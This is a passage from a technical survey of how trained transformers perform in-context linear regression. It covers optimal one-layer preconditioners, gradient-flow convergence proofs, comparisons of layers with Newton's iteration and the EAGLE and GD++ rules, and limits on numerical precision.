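*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) considers the worst shift of a given size in linear regression. Each task is a weight vector, and an imagined adversary may choose any distribution of weight vectors within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expected one. This distance is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, adding the same vector of length ρ to every task moves the distribution by ρ. Unlike a bound on χ², a bound on Wasserstein distance allows tasks that never occurred in pretraining.

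For one layer of linear attention with d-dimensional inputs and heads of dimension m, they state the bound

worst-case error ≤ expected error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√n + O(1/n)

From this they conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows like √m, so that doubling it takes heads four times as large.

This conclusion depends on two conflicting assumptions. The first is that the trained layer computes exact ridge regression. One layer of linear attention cannot generally do this. With a single input variable, ridge regression divides Σx_iy_i by Σx_i² + λ, which changes from prompt to prompt, but the layer can only multiply Σx_iy_i by a fixed number. The second assumption is that sensitivity to the task falls like √(d/m). The formula for ridge regression does not contain m, and neither does the sensitivity bound that Zhang and colleagues derive from it. They introduce the factor in their proof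 through what they call "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". If the layer did compute exact ridge regression, its robustness would be the same for every m.

Low sensitivity is also a poor measure of robustness here, because the correct answer changes with the task. A network that always predicts zero has no sensitivity, but it is wrong on almost every task. Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations in the proof assistant Lean, entering several standard results as axioms. The check confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises, but not that the premises describe a trained transformer.

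In their synthetic tests, the tolerable shift grew roughly like m^0.45. They also tested 21 pretrained language models by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70 per cent. With eight examples, Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters tolerated 44, 51, 59 and 47 per cent. The smallest model has heads of dimension 64 and the others 128, but tolerance varied more among the three models with the same head dimension than between the two smallest models. Zhang and colleagues treat these results as qualitative. A tolerance above one half suggests that the models relied partly on their pretraining, because a learner that followed the examples would have reversed its answers.

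## Does training find these solvers?

The guarantees for trained networks in the previous section assume that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Whether training produces a solver depends on which weights minimise the in-context loss, and on whether gradient descent reaches those weights from its starting point. The minima are usually easier to analyse than the path to them. For example, Park and colleagues' first theorem on regret-loss training describes only the minima.

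### The best single layer

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the minimum for one layer of linear attention. The inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the weight vector w comes from a standard Gaussian, and each prompt has n noiseless examples. At the minimum, the layer predicts ⟨w₁, x_q⟩ with

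w₁ = A · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

A = ((1 + 1/n) Σ + (tr Σ/n) I)⁻¹

where tr Σ is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. This is one gradient step from zero, with the preconditioner A in place of the step size.

The formula can be derived from S = XᵀX/n, the covariance of the inputs in a single prompt. Since y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩, the layer computes w₁ = ASw, which would equal w if A were S⁻¹. But S changes from prompt to prompt while A stays fixed, so the best A is the one that minimizes the average squared error, which requires A E[S²] = E[S]. For Gaussian inputs, E[S] = Σ and E[S²] = (1 + 1/n)Σ² + (tr Σ/n)Σ, which gives the formula.

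With many examples, S hardly varies and A approaches Σ⁻¹. With few examples, the term containing tr Σ acts like a ridge penalty and shortens the step, most of all in directions where the inputs vary little. The table shows this for a diagonal Σ with entries 4 and 1.

| Examples per prompt | First entry of A | Second entry of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.625 |
| 100 | 0.245 | 0.943 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 1 |

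Ahn and colleagues prove that these weights are a global minimum. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that, for a related data distribution, a model at any global minimum computes one gradient step.

One step still solves the problem poorly. If Σ is the identity and the inputs have d dimensions, the error at the minimum is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) times the error of always predicting zero. With d = 20 and n = 40 examples, that is 34 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent for Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer on the same kind of task.

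Ahn and colleagues find a minimum of the same form for ReLU attention and standard Gaussian inputs, if the attention scores ignore the labels. Its step is about twice as large with long prompts, because ReLU discards the roughly half of examples whose inner product with the query is negative.

### Critical points with several layers

For models with more layers, Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that the layers change only the labels. Layer ℓ then takes a gradient step with its own preconditioner A_ℓ, and training becomes a search for the best preconditioners. For two layers, standard Gaussian inputs and symmetric preconditioners, they prove that some global minimum has diagonal preconditioners, so each coordinate has its own step size.

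For any larger number of layers, their result concerns critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training can stop at a critical point even if it is only a saddle point or a poor local minimum. They consider the family of weights A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹, with which the transformer runs gradient descent using the preconditioner Σ⁻¹ and a different step size in each layer. They prove that the gradient gets as close to zero as desired within this family. The proof constructs a path that stays inside the family and lowers the loss at least as fast as gradient flow. Because the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient must eventually become tiny along the path.

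In this theorem, w is Gaussian with covariance Σ⁻¹ instead of I. This makes the result natural, because multiplying the inputs by Σ^(−1/2) gives a problem with standard Gaussian inputs and weights, whose distributions are the same in every direction.

Ahn and colleagues also prove that the loss can have several critical points, and they don't show that the others correspond to solvers. In their experiments, however, training reached the expected family. They trained three-layer networks with the Adam optimiser on five-dimensional inputs, with 20 examples per prompt and a Σ with condition number 16. Over five runs with different Σ, the loss fell almost to zero and all three preconditioners approached multiples of Σ⁻¹. When they also let the layers change the inputs, the trained layers progressively improved the condition number, and later layers took larger steps.

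### Gradient flow for one layer

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training can reach the one-layer minimum. They used the same architecture and data as Ahn and colleagues' one-layer theorem, and analyzed gradient flow on the loss averaged over unlimited prompts.

The loss is not convex because the prediction depends on a product vB, where the number v comes from the value weights and the matrix B from the keys and queries. If v and B both start at zero, their gradients are zero and training never begins. Zhang and colleagues start v at a small number σ and B at σ times a random matrix of norm one with no negative eigenvalues. All other relevant weights start at zero. With this start, v and the norm of B stay equal throughout training, and gradient flow converges to the minimum that Ahn and colleagues found.

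If the layer is trained on prompts with N examples and tested on prompts with m, its error is at most of order 1/m + 1/N². Lengthening the test prompt does not reduce the second term, because N determines the shrinkage in A. With 20-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs and N = 40, the layer's prediction approaches only 66 per cent of the correct value as the test prompt grows.

Zhang and colleagues also prove convergence when the input covariance varies between training prompts, although the resulting layer still performs poorly on new covariances. *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions* (2024) extends the convergence proof to tasks where w comes from one of several groups, provided the average w is zero.

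### Looped layers that learn several steps

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* studies a network that takes several steps by applying one linear attention layer L times with the same weights. It uses the same data as Ahn and colleagues' multi-layer theorem. Training can adjust a preconditioner A and a vector u that mixes the inputs into the labels. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that at every global minimum u is zero and, for long enough prompts, A is close to Σ⁻¹. At these minima, the network takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

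For Σ = I and u fixed at zero, they also prove that gradient flow lowers the loss to a floor that shrinks as prompts get longer. For example, with one input dimension and unlimited examples, the loss is (1 − a)^(2L), whose slope is zero only at the solution a = 1. In general, Gatmiry and colleagues show that the gradient can't vanish while the loss is well above the floor, so the flow can't get stuck there. The loss curve is flatter around a = 1 when L is large, and networks with more loops converged more slowly in their experiments.

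The theorem on the minimum requires extremely long prompts. Its condition is 8Ld²/√n ≤ 2^(−2L), where L is the number of loops, d is the number of dimensions, and n is the number of examples per prompt. With five loops and ten dimensions, n must be at least about 17 trillion. In the experiments, A came close to the identity even with fewer examples than dimensions.

Huang and colleagues also point out that the guaranteed loss is higher than what a single gradient step achieves, for every prompt length, so the theorem doesn't show that looping helps. With sharper estimates of how S varies, they prove that gradient flow can reach any loss above roughly (L²d log²d/n)^L, if L is of order log d. Ignoring constants, this bound starts to be useful at about 1,300 examples in the case above. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also shows that looped transformers can implement multi-step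 gradient descent with a reasonable number of examples, if the inputs are well conditioned.

Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance. The architecture already forces the network to repeat a single update, and training produced an update that converges.

### Training on written-out steps

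Huang and colleagues' one-layer network can take one gradient step for each estimate of w that it writes into its prompt. The inputs and w are standard Gaussian, and n needs to exceed d only by logarithmic factors. The best single step has size n/(n + d + 1), which is Ahn and colleagues' preconditioner for Σ = I. With suitable weights and about log d intermediate estimates, the network reduces the error to an inverse power of d.

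They prove that gradient flow finds such weights in time of order log d + log(1/ε), where ε is the target training loss. The proof again assumes special starting weights. Two matrices share their eigenvectors and have no eigenvalues near zero, one entry stays fixed at −1 throughout training, and everything else starts at zero.

The training targets are the successive estimates of gradient descent with a fixed step size, and only the last target is the true w. The theorem therefore shows that a transformer can learn to imitate gradient descent from worked examples. A looped network has much less help, because it is trained only on the final answers, but it still learns gradient descent.

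A network trained to imitate correct steps must later continue from its own estimates, so its errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the total error stays small, including for new input covariances whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2/η and away from both limits, where η is the step size in the training data. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) uses the same setting to compare the training loss with the loss when the network continues from its own output.

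### Softmax attention and normalised gradient descent

Softmax attention turns out to suit logistic regression well. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, store each example as z_i = y_i x_i, with y_i = ±1, and the current classifier θ in the last token. In place of the logistic loss they use the closely related exponential loss:

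L(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i exp(−⟨θ, z_i⟩)

Its negative gradient is the sum of the z_i weighted by exp(−⟨θ, z_i⟩)/n. Dividing by L(θ) makes these weights sum to one, and they are then exactly the softmax weights for the attention scores −⟨θ, z_i⟩. One softmax head therefore computes

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)/L(θ)

without any approximation. Suppose two examples have ⟨θ, z_i⟩ equal to 0 and 2. Their softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If both values were larger by 5, the plain gradient would be about 148 times smaller, but the softmax weights and the normalised step would be the same. After many layers, θ points towards the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. The bound on the error in direction is proportional to 1/L for L layers.

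Zhang and Cao then train one such layer to reproduce a single step of plain gradient descent with step size α. The inputs are Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, the starting θ is a random vector of length one, and n must be at least of order d². All weights start at zero. This would not work with linear attention, but softmax still averages the examples when all scores are zero, which gives the value weights a gradient. Training by gradient descent changes only two numbers in the weight matrices, and brings them close to the values that make the layer implement normalised gradient descent with step size αe^(σ²/2).

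Zhang and Cao suggest that transformers may discover algorithms that differ from the one they learn from, but their setting supports only a weaker conclusion. With many examples and dimensions, L(θ) is close to e^(σ²/2) for almost every θ of length one, so the plain and normalised steps are nearly the same on the training data. A softmax layer can produce only the normalised step. The two methods start to differ when θ grows, which happens when Zhang and Cao apply the trained layer repeatedly. They train only the single layer, but for the looped network they bound the error in direction by a term of order (log n)/(αL) plus one of order d/n, up to logarithms, for a wide class of input distributions.

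### Tasks with shared structure

In the theorems so far, w usually varies in every direction. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) study tasks where w varies in only some directions. They train one layer of linear attention by gradient flow on two groups of tasks. Each group has its own set of directions, and the two sets share some directions.

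Suppose two groups of tasks each use eight directions and share four of them, for twelve in total. If the total variance is one, each shared direction has variance 1/8, compared with 1/12 if a single group of tasks spread evenly over all twelve. From small starting weights, training learns the shared directions first, during a long plateau in the loss. A single number from the value weights multiplies the prediction in every direction, so once it has grown, the model learns the remaining directions quickly. Kwon and colleagues conclude that diverse tasks that share some directions shorten the plateau, although their estimate of the training time relies on an assumed form of the solution. They observed the same effect in a GPT-2 model.

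The trained layer generalises to any w in the span of the training directions, including combinations that never occurred in training, but it fails on any part of w outside that span. So training finds a solver for linear regression only within that subspace.

In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured how much such structure helps. They trained one transformer on quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients, and another on a hidden two-dimensional family of these functions. The table gives the mean squared error on new functions from the hidden family.

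| Examples | Trained on all quadratics | Trained on the hidden family | Ridge regression with 21 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

Learning the family in training reduces the problem from 21 unknowns to two. Because the examples contain no noise, an exact solver that knew the family would typically need only two of them, but the transformer still made errors with 20. With 20 examples, the network trained on all quadratics did much worse than ridge regression, so its training did not find even a standard linear solver.

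Shi and colleagues' theory covers the weights with the lowest training loss, but not how training reaches them. With enough training prompts, the error falls like n^(−1/3) up to logarithms, whatever the dimension of the inputs or the task family. This can take an enormous number of prompts. For a two-dimensional family of functions of five variables with smoothness 1, halving the error term due to limited training data takes about 700 times as many prompts.

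### What the proofs rely on

All the convergence proofs in this section average the loss over unlimited prompts, so the network can't memorise its training tasks. Kumano's result on adversarial training allows a limited number of tasks, but it applies only when a single matrix is trained.

Gaussian inputs simplify the proofs because their symmetry makes the gradient zero for most entries of the weight matrices, if those entries start at zero. This leaves only a few numbers or blocks to track. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (Ding, Lu et al., 2025) replaces the Gaussian examples with binary sequences in which each entry depends on the one before. Even for sequences of two entries, the best weights for one layer of linear attention have nonzero entries where the Gaussian solution has zeros. For longer sequences, the layer may be unable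 to reach the lowest loss in a larger parameter space, and finding weights that reach it is NP-hard in general. Training might still find good weights in typical cases, but the simple form of the one-layer solution depends on the Gaussian data.

Like Zhang and Cao's result, *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) goes beyond linear attention. It compares training a softmax layer on long prompts with training a linear layer on infinite ones. For Gaussian tokens and an infinite prompt, the softmax average is a linear function of the query, so the convergence proof for linear attention applies in the limit.

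Many of the proofs also merge the key and query matrices into one. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites work showing that training can follow a markedly different path when the matrices are separate. Kwon and colleagues keep them separate, but initialize both to the same small multiple of the identity.

The assumption that layers share weights has been harder to remove. Gatmiry and colleagues list convergence for layers with separate weights as an open problem, and none of the later results described here solves it. In their experiments, L separate layers reached about the same loss as one layer looped L times, but similar losses don't show that the separate layers take the same steps as the looped layer.

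## What do trained networks compute, layer by layer?

To find out which algorithm a trained network runs, researchers have compared its outputs with those of known solvers, fitted probes to its layers and, in the simplest cases, read the algorithm from its weights. The weights give the strongest evidence, but almost all of it comes from networks with linear attention. The evidence for softmax networks comes mainly from outputs and probes.

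### Matching the outputs of known solvers

Akyürek and colleagues trained 16-layer softmax transformers on regression with eight-dimensional inputs. On noiseless prompts, the predictions were very close to those of least squares. With fewer than eight examples, they matched the exact fit with the smallest norm. On noisy prompts, they matched ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². When this ratio was 1/4, their mean squared difference was 0.00003 from ridge regression with that λ and 0.0015 from least squares.

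Any network that nearly reaches the lowest loss has to make these predictions, so shallower networks are more informative. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues interpret this as transitions between algorithms. But gradient descent that stops early also behaves like ridge regression, because it has not yet fitted the directions with small eigenvalues. A single iterative solver that takes more steps in deeper networks could therefore produce the same sequence.

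von Oswald and colleagues made a more exact comparison with a single layer of linear attention. They tuned the step size of gradient descent to give the lowest average error after one step, and then compared the two methods' predictions and the weight vectors these implied. Both agreed almost perfectly. The agreement also held for inputs larger than those in training, where both methods did badly. When the researchers applied the trained layer 50 times, with each update reduced by a quarter, its error fell in the same way as that of gradient descent.

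### GD++, a variant that also changes the inputs

Linear attention networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they call GD++ describes these networks much better. Besides the usual update of the labels, each layer changes every input:

x_j ← x_j − γSx_j, where S = XᵀX

The query goes through the same linear map as the examples, so the correct prediction stays the same as long as the map is invertible. The map helps by lowering the condition number κ of S. It changes each eigenvalue μ of S to μ(1 − γμ)². In the two-example problem from earlier sections, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, setting γ = 0.1 changes them to 1.44 and 0.81. This lowers κ from 4 to about 1.8, so the next label update makes more even progress. If γ is too large, the map does harm. At γ = 0.25, for example, the larger eigenvalue becomes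 zero and the layer loses that direction.

For a two-layer looped network, GD++ has only two adjustable numbers, the step size and γ. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned them to reduce the regression error, not to imitate the network, yet GD++'s predictions matched the network's almost perfectly. The trained values of γ were also close to those that minimise the condition number. For a network with five separate layers, GD++ has ten adjustable numbers, and the match was again nearly perfect on the training distribution but weaker on inputs far outside it. A 12-layer network with MLP blocks and four heads of linear attention also behaved much like GD++.

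### Probing softmax networks for intermediate results

A network that solves for w might store intermediate quantities. Akyürek and colleagues looked for Xᵀy and the least-squares w in a 16-layer softmax network trained on four-dimensional inputs. Their probes selected which tokens to read and then applied either a linear map or a small MLP. Xᵀy became readable around layer 7 and w around layer 12, which is consistent with the formula w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where Xᵀy is needed to compute w. They also trained a control network on tasks that all had the same weight vector, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes recovered the quantities much less well from that network.

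The MLP probes worked better than the linear ones, which makes the result harder to interpret because a nonlinear probe may itself do part of the work of computing w from the stored information. Decoding Xᵀy also does little to narrow down which algorithm the network uses, since gradient descent, Newton's iteration and the conjugate gradient method all use it.

### Comparing each layer with Newton's iteration

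Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared successive layers with successive steps of several solvers. They also constructed a transformer that runs k steps of Newton's iteration in k + 8 layers. Its tokens store Mx_j instead of the whole matrix M, so their width grows only in proportion to d. In each Newton layer, attention uses Mx_i as both key and value and x_j as the query, and subtracts half of the resulting sum:

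Mx_j − ½ Σ_i Mx_i ⟨Mx_i, x_j⟩ = (M − ½MSM)x_j

The MLP block doubles (M − ½MSM)x_j to get (2M − MSM)x_j. Three layers before the iteration set up the starting matrix, and five layers after it compute the prediction.

The trained network was a 12-layer softmax transformer with eight heads per layer, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples, as in Garg and colleagues' experiment. The researchers froze the network and trained a new linear readout at each layer to get a prediction from it. They listed the layer's prediction errors at every position in a prompt, did the same for a solver after a given number of steps, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists. The table shows the number of steps with the highest average similarity. For gradient descent, they compared only every fiftieth step after the first.

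| Layer | Newton's iteration | Conjugate gradient | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| 7 | 14 | 12 to 17 | about 200 |
| 9 | 20 | 37 or more | 900 or more |

Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponds to about three Newton steps. After layer 9, both the network and Newton's iteration have nearly reached the least-squares solution. The number of gradient steps needed to match a layer grows roughly exponentially with depth. The Newton and gradient results are largely the same finding, since t Newton steps that start from a multiple of the identity are equivalent to 2ᵗ gradient steps.

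The results are good evidence against gradient descent with a fixed step size, but they don't single out Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues found a similar linear trend for BFGS, a method that builds up an approximate inverse from successive gradients, and they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They reject the conjugate gradient method because it needs too many steps to match the later layers. But at its best-matching step, it was as similar to the network as Newton's iteration was (0.982 against 0.980 at layer 7, and 0.994 against 0.993 at layer 9). With 20 unknowns and exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient finishes within 20 steps. A best match at 37 steps or more therefore depends on rounding errors, so the step count is a poor guide to the method's speed.

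The trained network also can't be a copy of the construction. With 12 layers, the construction can take four Newton steps, but the last layers of the trained network match about 21 steps. The construction lets every example attend to all the others, whereas the trained network uses causal attention. Three Newton steps multiply the degree of the solver's polynomial by about eight, but a layer of linear attention can at most triple it. The softmax network must therefore either use its nonlinear parts or have learned a polynomial that suits the training data better than Newton's.

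To test ill-conditioned problems, Fu and colleagues set half the eigenvalues of the input covariance to 100 and the other half to 1, and rotated the covariance at random for each prompt. The final layers again matched about 21 Newton steps, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge. Because the rotation changed with each prompt, a single preconditioner stored in the weights could not have solved the problem. However, the comparison with gradient descent at a single fixed step size overstates the difficulty for first-order methods. The eigenvalues fall into two groups, which a first-order method can handle quickly by varying its step size, although it would need more than two steps because sampling spreads the eigenvalues of S within each group.

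### What a retrained readout can show

A readout with a low error shows that a linear map can extract a good prediction from a layer. It doesn't show that the network itself forms that prediction or that later layers use it. The readout can even produce a better answer than any estimate in the layer. In the two-example problem, one and two gradient steps give predictions of 1.75 and 2.3125, while the correct answer is 4. If a layer contains both predictions, a linear readout can compute

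4 × 2.3125 − 3 × 1.75 = 4

The same combination is exact for every prompt whose eigenvalues are 4 and 1. A layer that stores several slow estimates can therefore appear to have run a much faster solver. This concern also applies to Yan and colleagues' probes for kernel regression.

Training a separate network for each depth avoids the need for retrained readouts, but networks of different depths may learn different methods. Giannou and colleagues trained such networks on linear regression and compared them with Newton's iteration and its higher-order variants. They found that models with layer normalisation performed significantly differently from models without it. Layer normalisation can perform division, which could let a network adapt its step size to each prompt. If one architecture matches a fixed-step solver, another may therefore not match it. In von Oswald and colleagues' small linear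 networks, layer normalisation made predictions less accurate and less similar to those of gradient descent, but it helped on inputs much larger than those in training.

### Lower layers that build features and upper layers that solve

In more realistic tasks, the output may be a linear function of some features of the input and not of the input itself. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, generated data of this kind with

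y_i = ⟨w, Φ(x_i)⟩ + noise

where Φ is a fixed neural network with one to four layers. Because Φ is the same in every prompt, the transformer can store it in its weights, but it has to infer w from the examples. Their construction first computes the features, then copies them next to the outputs, and finally runs ridge regression by gradient descent.

Trained 12-layer softmax transformers came close to the best possible accuracy, and linear probes showed roughly this order of operations. The features became easier to read through the lower layers, then harder in the upper ones, while the error of a probe for the best ridge prediction fell steadily. When Φ had four layers, the features appeared in the input tokens at layer 5 and in the output tokens at layer 6, and the prediction began to improve at layer 7. Von Oswald and colleagues saw similar copying in a two-layer network that received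 inputs and outputs as separate tokens. Just before the network's loss dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token. The network then matched one gradient step rather than two, as expected if the first layer merged each input with its output.

Guo and colleagues also tested the upper layers by themselves, which is stronger evidence than a probe because it shows what those layers can do. They took a network trained with a three-layer Φ, removed the first four layers, and gave the rest ordinary linear regression problems. Because the upper layers work on input in a learned format, the researchers trained a small new layer to translate the data. With a one-layer transformer as the translator, the upper layers solved the problems almost optimally, while a one-layer transformer alone did no better than a trivial predictor. So most of the linear learning must happen in the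 upper layers, although the experiment doesn't identify the solver they use.

### Reading the rule from the weights

Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights of their trained one-layer network with those constructed to perform gradient descent. The two sets matched after correcting for the arbitrary scale of the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and a network using their average had the same loss as either one. The comparison gave the same result for looped networks and GD++. For a network with five separate layers, however, simple rescaling was not enough, and averaging the weights increased the loss.

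*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) extracts a complete rule from networks with several separate layers. The task is to fill in a missing block D of a matrix

[A, C; B, D]

whose rank equals that of A. Each row is a token. The rows of A serve as example inputs and those of C as their outputs, while the rows of B are queries whose answers form D. With a single query and a single output column, this is ordinary regression. In the experiments, A had 18 rows and 18 columns, D was a 2 × 2 block, and the matrices had rank 10 and condition numbers of around 1,000. Half the training matrices also contained noise.

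The researchers first removed attention heads. Going from eight heads per layer to one hardly changed the error. The two weight products were then almost diagonal, and after the researchers set small entries to zero and grouped similar ones, each layer had only three distinct nonzero values. Multiplying out the attention update with these weights gives a rule they call EAGLE:

(A; B) ← (A; B)(I − ηρAᵀA)

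(C; D) ← (C; D) − γρ(A; B)AᵀC

Here ρ is 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of A. Both lines use the blocks' values from before the update. D starts at zero and ends as the negative of the answer, like the query's label in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

The first line brings the singular values of A closer together by shrinking large ones more than small ones. The second line is a gradient step on the labels. The next table shows the rule applied to the two-example problem, with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the values in the paper's convergence theorem. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.25, and the correct prediction is 4.

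| Layers | Largest singular value of A divided by smallest | EAGLE prediction | Gradient descent prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 1.750 | 1.750 |
| 2 | 1.151 | 2.814 | 2.313 |
| 3 | 1.025 | 3.709 | 2.734 |
| 4 | 1.001 | 3.986 | 3.051 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 4.000 | 3.288 |

Once the ratio is close to 1, each layer roughly squares its distance from 1. If one rescales A after every layer so that its largest singular value is 1, the first line becomes

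A ← ½(3I − AAᵀ)A

This is a Newton–Schulz iteration, closely related to the rule M → 2M − MSM. Unlike that rule, EAGLE changes the data until a single gradient step solves the system, without ever forming an inverse explicitly. The number of layers needed grows like log κ + log log(1/ε), as with Newton's iteration.

For a single query and output, EAGLE performs the same updates as GD++. The 2025 paper argues against calling them gradient descent, because the training data contain no weight vector for the network to optimise and because the conditioning happens alongside the solving. The updates show that a network can converge at a second-order rate without storing an inverse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this, citing later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) on a variant of gradient descent that mimics Newton's iteration. Their similarity measure therefore does not establish which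 of the two kinds of solver their softmax network resembles.

### How closely EAGLE describes the network

EAGLE reproduces the network's activations after each layer with a mean squared difference of less than 6·10⁻⁴ per entry. The largest value in the unrestricted case is 5.3·10⁻⁴, so a typical entry differs by about 0.023. Entries of the original matrices are typically about 0.3 to 0.4 in size, so the match is close but not exact.

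The scale ρ is a more important difference. EAGLE computes ρ for each matrix, but the network's weights contain a fixed value for each layer, suited to the largest matrices in a typical training batch. The trained network has η ≈ 1 and γ ≈ 1.9. With η = 1 and an exact ρ, the first line would reduce the largest singular value to zero. The fixed value avoids this for most prompts because their matrices are smaller. The paper attributes occasional spikes in the training loss to unusually large matrices, which fits this explanation. The convergence theorem applies to EAGLE with ρ computed for each matrix, so it does not directly cover the trained network.

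The same rule appeared when the researchers restricted the network in two ways. In one case, they reduced the query and key dimension from 20 to 5. The network then projected A and B onto five seemingly random directions before applying the rule, and took more steps to converge. The activations matched the rule most closely here, but this version of the rule includes a projection taken from the network's own weights, which makes a close match easier.

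In the other case, several simulated machines each held a part of A and B, with one attention head per machine, and all of them shared C and D. Each machine applied EAGLE to its own part and sent the others only its changes to C and D, even though training did not penalise communication and the architecture allowed them to send everything. The machines can't improve the conditioning of the combined data beyond a certain point, so convergence slows when their parts of the data overlap strongly.

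All the networks in this study use linear attention and have no MLP blocks. Von Oswald and colleagues examined the weights of a single softmax-attention layer. With one head, the trained layer could not match a step of gradient descent. Adding a second head brought it much closer, though it was still less accurate than the gradient step. The unwanted parts of the two heads' key–query products had opposite signs and nearly cancelled, which suggests that the layer subtracts one head from the other to get nearly linear weights, much as in Cheng and colleagues' construction.

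## Where do trained networks fall short of numerical solvers?

Trained networks resemble numerical solvers most closely on prompts like those in training, and at accuracies that are high by statistical standards. By contrast, a solver such as gradient descent works on any system whose eigenvalues suit its step size, and it keeps gaining correct digits until rounding errors stop it. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested transformers for both properties in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*.

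### An error that stops falling

Liu and colleagues trained softmax transformers on systems with 20 equations and 5 unknowns. The equations contained no noise, so they determined the solution exactly. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which limits the mean squared error to about 10⁻¹⁴ at best.

At first, the error fell faster with each added layer than it does with each step of gradient descent, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' results. But the gains soon shrank. Networks with 64 layers were hardly more accurate than those with 32, and the lowest error was about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent's error kept falling to the rounding limit, almost a million times lower. An error of 10⁻⁸ means roughly four correct digits. That is plenty for most predictions but can be too few for a physical simulation, which feeds each result into the next calculation.

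A second test used a 12-layer transformer trained on systems whose matrices had singular values between 1 and 5. Making the solutions, and therefore the targets, ten times larger raised the network's squared error by a factor of 10⁸. For gradient descent with a fixed number of steps from zero, the squared error would rise by a factor of 100, because the whole calculation scales up by ten. The eigenvalues stayed the same, so a badly suited step size does not explain the result.

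### Why multiplication is hard for softmax

Gradient descent and Newton's iteration need only three kinds of operation: copying entries between tokens, applying linear maps and multiplying entries. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on each operation separately. Two layers were enough to copy and to apply linear maps with an error of 10⁻⁸. For multiplication, the error was still 10⁻⁶ with eight layers, and adding heads or widening the network helped little.

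They also prove that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly for all inputs. The values are linear in the inputs, and the layer outputs a weighted average of them, so the output can grow at most in proportion to the inputs, while a square grows faster. The same argument applies to any number of layers with ReLU or GeLU MLP blocks, because these blocks also grow at most in proportion to their inputs. Linear attention does not have this limit because its update is a polynomial.

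This doesn't contradict the softmax constructions in earlier sections, which multiply only approximately and only for inputs within a fixed range. For example, Yan and colleagues' method needs about 3,200 hidden units to square a number between −1 and 1 with an error of 10⁻⁷, while Ching and colleagues gain precision by adding MLP blocks. The theorem rules out exact intermediate products such as Xᵀy, but not exact least-squares predictions, which grow only in proportion to the targets.

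Akyürek and colleagues' formula for multiplying with GeLU shows how an approximation can fail in both of Liu and colleagues' tests. Its error grows roughly with the fourth power of the inputs, so the squared error rises from about 10⁻¹⁶ for 0.01 × 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸ for 0.1 × 0.1. Shrinking the inputs first avoids this problem, but the formula then subtracts nearly equal numbers, and scaling the result back up magnifies the rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, the best scaling leaves a relative error of about 0.00005. The trained networks may multiply in some other way, but any approximation fitted to the training range can quickly become inaccurate outside it.

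### Inputs from directions missing in training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead of their size. Like Garg and colleagues, they used 20-dimensional inputs and 40 examples, but drew all the training inputs from a random ten-dimensional subspace. The trained network predicted well on new prompts from this subspace. Its error was much larger on inputs from the ten perpendicular directions, and grew steadily as the researchers mixed more of these directions into the inputs. Least squares works equally well in both subspaces. Restricting the weight vector w instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

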